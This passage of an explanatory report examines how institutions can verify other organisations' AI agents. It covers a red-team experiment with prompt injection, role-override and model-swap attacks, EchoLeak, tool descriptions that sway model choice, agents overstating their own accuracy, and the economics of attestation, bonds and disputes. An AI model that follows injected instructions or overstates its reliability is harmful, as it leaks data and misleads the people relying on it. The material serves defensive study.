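The first three apply before the agent's model runs, and the policy rules apply whenever the agent reads from or writes to a database. A fifth part of the design keeps a signed log but does not block anything.

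The experiment covered 14 attacks, each written in five different wordings. Every wording was run three times on each of five models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), for 75 trials per attack. Five language models then read each transcript and decided by majority vote whether the attack had been stopped.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed. An asterisk marks a value that Nguyen and Husain inferred from how the checks work, without running the trials.

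| Attack | No checks | + Identity | + Trust | + Configuration | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Certificate from an authority outside the federation | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | 54* | 100 | 100* | 100* |
| Authority vouches for another organisation's agent | 75 | 75* | 100 | 100* | 100* |
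| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered system prompt | 27 | 27* | 27* | 100 | 100* |
| Processed transaction submitted again | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Agent told to ignore its role and reveal private data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
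| Staff member asks for a bulk export | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Collusion | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Average | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Even without checks, many attacks failed because the model refused an obviously harmful request. Model replacement never failed that way, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work and its normal-looking answers didn't reveal the swap. This is the study's strongest argument for measuring an agent's configuration, and it matches the hospital's worry about the centre. Model replacement accounts for about 7 points of the average (100 ÷ 14), half of what the configuration check adds.

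In the compromised-partner test, the partner sends shared material containing a hidden instruction, and the check works by refusing all contact with a partner that someone has already revoked. The test therefore measures whether revocation takes effect, but not whether anyone would notice the compromise. The success rate is 93 per cent rather than 100 largely because Nguyen and Husain counted four trials in which no judge returned a verdict as failures of the defence.

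Two of the policy rules helped but left gaps. When one organisation told another to mark a student as graduated, the request passed the entry checks, but one rule blocked the second agent from writing the change to its database. That rule applies only if the agent writes through the expected function. The other rule, against repeated transactions, relies on a transaction number, which some models left out.

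The checks hardly affected the agents' success at ordinary tasks. In 90 trials of six such tasks, the agents succeeded 82 times (91 per cent) without the checks and 83 times (92 per cent) with them. All the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

### Prompt injection and collusion

In the injection attack, a hidden instruction in a student's advising notes told the agent to output text chosen by the attacker. The checks had no effect on it because the sender had a valid certificate and the agent was running the approved model, tools and prompt.

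A hospital could face the same attack through a referral letter that an agent reads along with the blood count. Forough and colleagues cite a real example from elsewhere, EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Such an attack doesn't change the installed software, so a measurement would still match.

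The average of 52 per cent hides large differences between models. Two never resisted the injection, and one resisted it in 93 per cent of trials. For this attack, choosing a better model would have helped far more than any of the checks. But all the trials used variations on one attack, and a determined attacker would look for wordings that work on the resistant model.

In the case labelled collusion, a single request combines a student's financial data from one office with grades from another to build a profile. The software cannot distinguish this from an honest request that needs data from both offices, so a rule against such requests would also block legitimate work. The log instead flags them for a person to review. The average containment of 32 per cent comes only from the models' own refusals.

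Reviewing the flags could be a lot of work. One of the six ordinary tasks also reads from two offices, so the log flags it too, by design. If there were 1,000 such honest requests for every malicious one, a reviewer would have to check about 1,000 flags to find the malicious request, and the data would already have been released.

Microsoft's toolkit for controlling agents has the same two gaps. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit doesn't detect hidden instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning, or recognize when a series of permitted actions is harmful as a whole. It can still block an individual action that the rules forbid.

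That suggests limiting what a hijacked agent can do as a practical defence. If the centre's agent can read only the count it has been sent and reply only to the hospital, a hidden instruction can still make it misreport that count, but can't make it send other patients' records elsewhere. Nguyen and Husain similarly suggest limiting which fields each office's agent can return, though they haven't tested this.

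### How much weight the result can bear

The rise in the detection rate from 43 to 84 per cent is an average over 14 attacks that the researchers chose. Detection reaches 100 per cent for eight of them, each time because a check tests for exactly what the attack changes. If a test swaps the model and the software compares the model's identity with the approved one, a detection rate of 100 per cent shows that the program works as written, but not how the check would fare against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get past it.

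No check measurably improved containment of four of the attacks: the prompt injection, the collusion, the bulk export and the agent told to ignore its role. Their average containment was 55.5 per cent at the start and 58 per cent at the end. The total therefore depends on which attacks are listed. If half of all attacks were prompt injections and the rest were spread evenly over the other thirteen cases, containment would rise from about 47 to 69 per cent.

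Nine of the table's 70 individual values are inferred. The inferences are sound, because a check on keys can't affect a request with a valid key, and a request that one check refuses never reaches the next. Containment still rises from 40 to 80 per cent without the three attacks that have inferred values, so those values have little effect on the result.

The unexplained changes are more troubling. Resistance to the attack in which an agent is told to ignore its role rose from 44 to 69 per cent as unrelated checks were added. Resistance to the bulk export attack fell from 96 to 77 per cent. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise. But with 75 independent trials and a true rate near one half, the standard error of the difference between two columns is about 8 points, so a swing of 25 is hard to explain by chance alone, especially since the same models and wordings recur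 in every column, which should make the columns more alike.

Faulty runs may explain part of the change. In the first two columns, three of the five models sometimes returned an empty reply or hit a usage limit, and the results for the first eleven attacks include those trials. The jumps to 100 per cent from 0, 20 or 27 are too large for this to matter, but a change of 10 or 15 points in this table isn't good evidence of a real difference.

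Four of the five judge models were also among the models under test, so the judges were not independent of the agents. They agreed on 96 per cent of votes, but models can make the same mistake. This matters mainly for injection and collusion, where the judges had to interpret what the agent had done. When the software refused a request outright, there was hardly anything to judge.

The models were small or already old by late 2026. Newer ones might refuse more of these requests, which would raise the starting figure and make the checks look less valuable. They might also be better at finding an action that no rule covers. The checks at the entrance run in ordinary code, so their results should carry over to newer models, but the policy rules' results depend on which functions a model calls.

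With 90 trials in each condition, the result for honest tasks doesn't rule out a real loss of about 7 percentage points. The tasks also covered only normal operation. They didn't include a legitimate model update that nobody had yet approved, which is probably the most common reason a configuration check would interrupt honest work.

### One process, not two institutions

All eight simulated organisations ran in a single process on one computer, so no signature crossed a network. The attack trials involved only two of the organisations, and most cases stayed within one. When a request already inside the federation moved to a second organisation, the only entry check was whether the partner organisation had been revoked.

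The certificates' expiry dates were also outside the signed text, so an attacker could change them. In the case that the study's table labels "stolen certificate", the attacker used a certificate from outside the federation. The researchers didn't test an attacker who had stolen a genuine certificate and its private key, and they acknowledge that the design can't detect stolen keys by itself.

The configuration check was even further from what the hospital needs. The testbed software compared an agent with its approved setup in the same process, without a signed report. In the example, the centre would be checking its own agent, but the hospital wants to check that agent itself. The software also identified the tool by the names of its module and function, so an attacker who kept both names might get past the check.

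Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package that comes closer to this. Each organisation's certificate authority writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. With every request, the agent's machine sends a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation checks the report against the token. If the centre's agent called the hospital's, the hospital could refuse the request if the centre's agent was not running the approved model. The figures of 43 and 84 per cent come from the testbed, not this package.

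The package also has two gaps that protected hardware and outside auditors might fill. The report comes from the centre's own machine, and Nguyen and Husain state that the software can't detect a false report from a compromised machine. The centre's own authority also supplies the approved values, so a dishonest centre could approve the cheaper model, report it truthfully, and pass every check. The package is therefore better at protecting the centre and its partners from someone who tampers with the agent than at protecting the hospital from the centre. To protect itself from the centre, the hospital would have to compare the report with values in the auditor's attestation and require a chip's signature on the report.

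### Other experiments

Published tests of rival systems would help show whether these results are typical. Nguyen and Husain looked at several open-source tools in October 2026, including Microsoft's toolkit, and found no way for a receiving organisation to check which model and tools a caller was running. Microsoft reported detection rates for its prompt-injection detector but said it had not yet published a benchmark of how often attacks succeed against its enforcement rules. Nguyen and Husain found no such figures for the other tools.

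Two other experiments are indirectly relevant. Liu and Yu used altered path records to compare designs for linking records, but didn't change any agent's model or instructions. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than 75 per cent of malicious commands succeeded when agents ran without isolation from the rest of the computer. This supports isolating agents, whoever runs them, but the evaluation didn't measure whether one institution can verify another's agents.

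## What happens when a correctly signed claim is false?

In November the hospital discovers that the laboratory's agent has misread dozens of blood counts. The accreditation body's attestation is false, but it is still in force and its signature verifies under the pinned key. The body signed it itself, and the key was not stolen.

There are at least four ways this could have happened:

| Failure | What happened | What might have revealed it |
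|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The answer key had errors, so the agent got credit for wrong readings | Another assessor repeats the test with a correct key |
| Lapsed claim | The agent passed in September, and the laboratory changed its model in October | A report of what the agent is running now |
| Wrong test | The test covered healthy adults and common anaemias, but the hospital also sends counts from cancer patients | Someone compares the test with the hospital's actual work |
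| Paid attester | The laboratory paid the body $20,000 to record a pass | Results that are worse than the body predicted |

In all four cases the signature check correctly passes, because the body signed this text and nobody has changed it since. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for markets in which autonomous agents put down deposits, gives figures for a similar problem with agents' outputs. It puts a hash check's chance of catching a substituted output near 1, and its chance of catching an output with the right format but the wrong meaning near 0.

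A claim can go out of date quickly. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about a product that controls agents' permissions and found that none were unmet. The assessment covers version 26.2, which FIOR released four days before it announced the result. FIOR's chief executive said the process took under six months. Even if an assessment took only two months, a company that updates its product monthly would usually be selling a version that nobody has assessed.

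A test can also omit cases the agent will face in use, without anyone noticing. If one blood count in 1,000 shows leukaemia and the testing body draws 200 counts at random, the test has an 82 per cent chance of containing no leukaemia. An agent that never recognises the disease could then get full marks, and the attestation's scope, "adult patients", would still cover the hospital's leukaemia patients.

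### Why agents overstate what they can do

The hospital wanted an outside opinion because agents are poor judges of their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated its chance of being correct. The estimates averaged 73, 77 and 61 per cent, but the actual success rates were 35, 22 and 27 per cent. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but didn't remove it. The tasks were hard, so the gap might be smaller on routine work.

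Providers can also gain by overstating how good their tools are. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave language models a choice between two identical tools and added one sentence to the description of one of them, claiming that it was the most effective and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool with the added claim in 78.3 per cent of cases and the other in 10.5 per cent. The researchers presented the tools in both orders, so position doesn't explain the difference. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but a provider loses nothing by adding such a claim.

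*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* uses an argument that the economist George Akerlof made in 1970 to explain what this leads to. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"), they pay only an average price. Sellers of good products find that price too low and leave, so the average falls and more sellers leave.

The paper applies this to agents that are either reliable or unreliable. Both kinds can publish the same description for free. If one description earned more trust than another, every provider would switch to it, and it would no longer distinguish reliable agents from unreliable ones. Callers therefore treat all agents as average. A laboratory that spends money to make its agent more reliable gets no more work than one that doesn't, so it has no reason to spend the money.

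In the paper's simulation, reliable agents are right 92 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 55 per cent, and half the providers have invested in reliability at the start. When callers accept descriptions at face value, investment falls to near zero within a few rounds, and callers get the right answer about 55 per cent of the time. When providers lose 1.5 times what they gain by overclaiming, 58 per cent of them invest in reliability, and callers can now identify those providers and get the right answer nearly 92 per cent of the time. The change happens when the loss from overclaiming equals the gain.

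The difference grows along a chain of agents. Five unreliable agents in a row are all correct only 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵). Five reliable ones, with a check at each step that catches half the errors, are all correct more than 80 per cent of the time. But these values are all the paper's own choices, and its simulation assumes a perfect judge of right and wrong and uses no language model. The simulation confirms that the algebra works but can't show how large the effect is in practice.

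The predicted collapse also depends on callers who never learn from experience. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger who picks an agent from an open directory. It fits the hospital less well, since the hospital sends the same laboratory 100 counts a month and can stop sending them.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested whether outside information helps people choose between AI systems. Participants made predictions over ten rounds in each of three tasks and could delegate each prediction to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it helped less when lemons dominated. Even when participants saw everything, they delegated only about 58 per cent of predictions to systems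 that were right 90 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence that outside information helps buyers, but the scores shown were all genuine, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an attester lies.

### Does attestation only move the problem?

An attestation lets all fifty hospitals share the cost of one careful test. But it separates good agents from bad ones only if it is harder for bad agents to get.

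The paper states the condition exactly. Let *g* be what a bad laboratory gains by passing for a good one, *c*_H what a good laboratory pays for the credential, and *c* the extra that a bad one would have to spend. Good laboratories get the credential and bad ones don't when:

*c*_H ≤ *g* and *c*_H + *c* > *g*

Suppose passing for a good laboratory is worth $100,000 and accreditation costs a good laboratory $10,000. A bad one stays away only if passing the test would cost it more than $100,000 in total. If it can buy a pass for $20,000, it will, and the credential no longer distinguishes good laboratories from bad ones. The proof assumes an honest test, so it doesn't cover an attester that can be paid to pass a bad laboratory.

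*Capability Advertisement* raises this "fatal-looking" objection itself and answers in part that nobody has to depend on attesters. A hospital that accepts none can still test agents itself, so the paper argues that if an attester is corrupt, the hospital loses only the savings from relying on attestations. That is true once the hospital knows about the corruption. Until then, it skips its own tests because of the false attestation, and is worse off than if it had never seen one.

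The rest of the answer is a set of remedies, which have to work before the hospital would otherwise find out.

### Repeating the test

Under the paper's first remedy, the accreditation body signs a statement that it ran a named public test with certain settings, and attaches the full transcript, rather than giving only a verdict. Anyone who doubts the result can run the test again.

Exact repetition is possible under strict conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that runs language models so that others can reproduce every output bit for bit. Two machines with the same type of graphics processor ran 1,000 prompts, and all the hashes matched over 10,000 runs. Between two different types of processor, no hashes matched, although the models' internal scores differed by only about 0.0000001. An outsider would therefore need the same hardware, software and model as the laboratory, and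 a laboratory that rents its model from another company can't supply it.

An approximate repeat of the assessment may be enough to expose a false claim. If the body reports 95 per cent accuracy and the real figure is 85 per cent, a second assessor using 200 fresh counts would probably find about 170 correct answers instead of 190. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

Repeating a test usually exposes an invented result, and it exposes a lapsed claim if the model has changed since the first test. It doesn't reveal a faulty answer key unless the second assessor uses a different key, and it doesn't reveal a badly chosen test, which gives the same misleading score every time. *Capability Advertisement* concedes that some abilities can't be retested easily, for example when the test has to stay secret or the agent's outputs vary. Advice on a treatment that takes five years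 to succeed or fail would also be hard to retest. In such cases, other institutions again have only the attester's word for the claim.

### Public logs

If the assessing body publishes every attestation in a log that nobody can edit, it can't show one hospital a pass and another a fail, or quietly delete an embarrassing verdict. The log also gives other assessors a list of results to check. But publishing the results doesn't verify them, and as *Capability Advertisement* notes, the log won't reveal whether the body picked easy test questions.

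A log that records only passes leaves another gap, because a laboratory can have a bad agent retested until it passes. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test by luck and the laboratory pays for ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The resulting attestation would be accurate about the passing attempt but would omit the failures. To prevent this, the body would have to log each test before it begins and report failures as well as passes.

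### Several attesters

A second accreditation body makes bribery more expensive, because the laboratory has to bribe both. The hospital can also compare the two bodies' decisions and investigate a body that passes agents the other rejects. But as with the combined error rates earlier, a second body doesn't help if both make the same mistake.

In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted the outcomes of tasks before anyone attempted them. All three agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. When instructed to look for problems, the models agreed on 44 per cent of the tasks and were right in 38 per cent of those cases. If two accreditation bodies use language models to grade an agent's readings, the hospital should give little weight to their agreement.

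### Comparing predictions with results

The hospital can also judge the body by what happens afterwards. *Capability Advertisement* treats this as the decisive remedy because it relies on results the caller sees for itself, so no second authority has to vouch for the first.

Suppose the body attests that the agent misreads 2 per cent of counts when it actually misreads 8 per cent. The hospital's haematologist rereads 100 counts, and the hospital raises an alarm if the agent misread six or more. The hospital would detect the false claim 82 per cent of the time. If the agent really did misread only 2 per cent, the hospital would raise a false alarm 1.6 per cent of the time.

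A hospital that sends 100 counts a month and rereads one in ten needs ten months to collect the 100 reread counts, and the accreditation lasts only twelve. The paper stresses this limit, that collusion is worthwhile until callers have seen enough results. If all fifty hospitals reread one count in ten and shared their findings, they would reach 100 in about six days. Shared reporting therefore looks more useful than any other change here, though it again means relying on other hospitals' word.

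To build a useful track record, the hospital should also compare predictions with results for each agent separately. If the body accredits forty agents and sells one false pass, the average error rate across all forty rises only from 2 to 2.15 per cent, which nobody would notice. Even separate records fail for rare diseases, because a hospital that sees one leukaemia in 1,000 blood counts would wait ten months for a single case.

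The threat of a ruined reputation deters only those who plan to stay in business. In the paper, an overclaiming agent's future loss is roughly *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *p* × *g*, where *g* is now the gain per period, *p* is the chance of detection in each period, and *δ* is the weight the agent's owner gives the next period relative to this one. If *p* is 0.1, a patient owner (*δ* = 0.95) stands to lose 1.9 times *g*. An owner with *δ* = 0.5 stands to lose only a tenth of *g*, and would cheat. The same reasoning applies to attesters, and one that can reopen under a new name has even less to lose.

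### When a bond deters

The body could deposit money that it forfeits if someone proves an attestation false. Whether this deters cheating depends on the gain, the chance of detection and the size of the bond. *EigenAI* gives a formula for its own operators. With a gain *G*, a chance of detection *p* and a bond *S*, cheating loses money on average when:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *S* < 0

The formula assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain as well as the bond. A bribed attester has usually been paid already, so the condition becomes *G* − *p* × *S* < 0, or *S* > *G*/*p*. The table shows how large the bond must be.

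| Chance of detection | $20,000 bribe, returned if caught | $20,000 bribe, kept | $100,000 bribe, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $180,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | $1,980,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

The last column is the one to plan for. If a false pass is worth $100,000 to the laboratory, it can raise its offer from $20,000 to nearly $100,000, so a bond based on the first offer is too small.

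Better detection reduces the necessary bond faster than anything else. *AgentCity* assumes that human review catches output with a wrong meaning 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and that comparing three runs catches it 33 to 67 per cent of the time. If the same rates held for false attestations, deterring a body that kept a $100,000 bribe would require a bond of about $111,000 to $143,000 with human review. A signature check alone cannot detect a false claim that is correctly signed, so no bond would be large enough.

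A single bond can also cover too many attestations to deter cheating. Suppose the bond is $250,000 and each false pass has a 10 per cent chance of detection. A body that sells one false pass for $20,000 has an expected loss of $25,000. If it sells six, it collects $120,000, and the chance that someone detects at least one is 47 per cent. Its expected loss is then about $117,000, so cheating is profitable. The bond has to grow with the number of attestations in force.

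An honest body that makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its attestations would also lose, at the same rate of detection, an average of $1,250 on each attestation it issues. It would probably pass that loss on to the laboratories in its fees, or avoid attesting to abilities that are hard to test.

Bad signatures are much easier to punish than bad claims, as *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026) shows. The paper proposes a shared ledger whose operators lose deposits for breaking the rules. Any honest operator can detect an attestation with an invalid signature. The heaviest penalty is for operators who inflate their own reputation through attesters they control, but the design detects this only through rules of thumb about who deals with whom.

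A bond that deters the body may not compensate the hospital. *Capability Advertisement* proposes paying the forfeited bond to the harmed caller. *EigenAI* describes paying it to whoever challenged the result and to those who checked it, while the remainder may go to the system's treasury or be destroyed. This gives challengers a reason to look for fraud but leaves the victims with nothing. Even if fifty harmed hospitals shared an entire $250,000 bond, each would get $5,000, an amount unrelated to the cost of a missed leukaemia.

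### Challenging an attestation

Once the haematologist has found eight errors in 100 counts, the hospital needs a way to contest the accreditation. Li and Xia specify a challenge record that identifies the contested attestation, the challenger, the grounds, the counter-evidence, the remedy requested and a deadline for the response. The hospital would attach the eight counts with both readings and ask the accrediting body to withdraw the accreditation and test again.

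A later record gives the decision, who made it, when it takes effect and how to appeal. If the decision calls for repairs, this record also lists the conditions that someone has verified. The original attestation stays in place beside these records.

The effective date matters because it determines which past readings the hospital has to recheck:

- After an honest mistake in the answer key, it should recheck everything since the accreditation began.
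- If the claim lapsed, it can start from the day in October when the laboratory changed the model.
- If the test left out cancer patients, only their counts are in doubt.
- If the body took a bribe, every agent it has accredited is suspect.

Before any dispute arises, the parties should name a person or institution other than the accreditation body to decide it. A body that was paid $20,000 for the attestation has a financial incentive to reject a challenge to it.

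While the decision is pending, someone bears the risk. Suppose the decision takes two months. If the fifty hospitals keep using the agent, they send it 10,000 counts in that time. With an error rate of 8 per cent instead of the 2 per cent the body promised, it misreads 600 more of them, and the patients and hospitals bear the consequences. If the hospitals stop at once, the laboratory loses two months of income, even though the challenge may be mistaken or malicious. A reasonable compromise is to keep using the agent only where a person rereads every count, with the hospitals paying for the extra staff time.

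Li and Xia's model doesn't cover who is legally responsible, so their records help establish what happened but don't determine who is liable. The institutions have to settle liability by contract, or a court will decide it later.

They can also limit the loss in advance. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) recommends spending caps, receipts, fresh confirmation from a person before any consequential action, and a way to undo the result. He writes mainly about consumers' agents, though he expects much of his advice to apply between businesses. Starting treatment for leukaemia is hard to undo, so the hospital should have a doctor confirm the reading first, however many valid attestations the agent has.

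### Claims about the physical world

Some false claims begin before any software is involved. Suppose a nurse swaps the labels on two patients' tubes. The laboratory's scanner signs a record of each label, the agent reads both counts correctly, and each patient gets the other's result. A temperature sensor in the courier's van can also sign an accurate reading of 4 °C while the blood sits on the dashboard in the sun. Testing the agent again wouldn't reveal either error, because the agent worked correctly.

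A new research centre hopes to make such claims easier to check. Kleppmann (2026) introduced it on 7 October in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, and the centre published its own announcement on 9 November. It has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. CCTI hypothesises that agents could use cryptographic proofs to verify each other's claims and reach agreements that would otherwise fail for lack of trust.

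Kleppmann's example is a steel company that claims to use a low-carbon process. A sample of the steel may reveal the process but not how the company's electricity and hydrogen were produced. The company could instead prove a set of indirect facts:

1. It downloads its bank transactions and uses a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that they came from the bank's website.
2. It links each payment to a digital invoice with product and emissions data.
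3. The records show that it bought renewable electricity and green hydrogen, and no coke for a blast furnace. The hydrogen supplier provides a similar proof of its own.
4. It also proves that it isn't reselling another producer's steel.
5. A zero-knowledge proof combines all this and shows the customer that the claim follows, without revealing the company's accounts.

A company that wanted to lie would have to arrange false records at a bank and several suppliers, which is harder than signing one false statement. But it might buy coke through a subsidiary with a different bank account, and the proof would still be valid for the accounts it covered, so someone has to confirm that the list of accounts is complete.

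CCTI describes its goal as verification without trusted intermediaries. Kleppmann's account is more modest. His example requires trust in the bank's web certificate, and he would also use trusted sensors, government websites and certification bodies. His approach would usefully spread trust over several parties that have less reason to lie about steel, but it would still rely on intermediaries.

The hospital could borrow the idea. If the laboratory reports 10,000 counts but its invoices show chemicals for only 4,000, it has probably invented results. The invoices wouldn't show whether the laboratory read a real count correctly or whose blood was in the tube.

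Kleppmann and his student Jessica have worked out a narrower case, in which a data centre proves to each customer the carbon emissions from that customer's computing. They simplified it by counting only emissions from electricity. CCTI has only just begun, and its thesis is still untested. It plans to use prototype agents to measure how far such proofs help strangers reach agreement. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists related work in the same programme, including a team that supplies data from autonomous manufacturing and another that embeds watermarks in robots' movements. Both concern the step where a physical event is recorded, which is where the nurse made the mistake with the labels.
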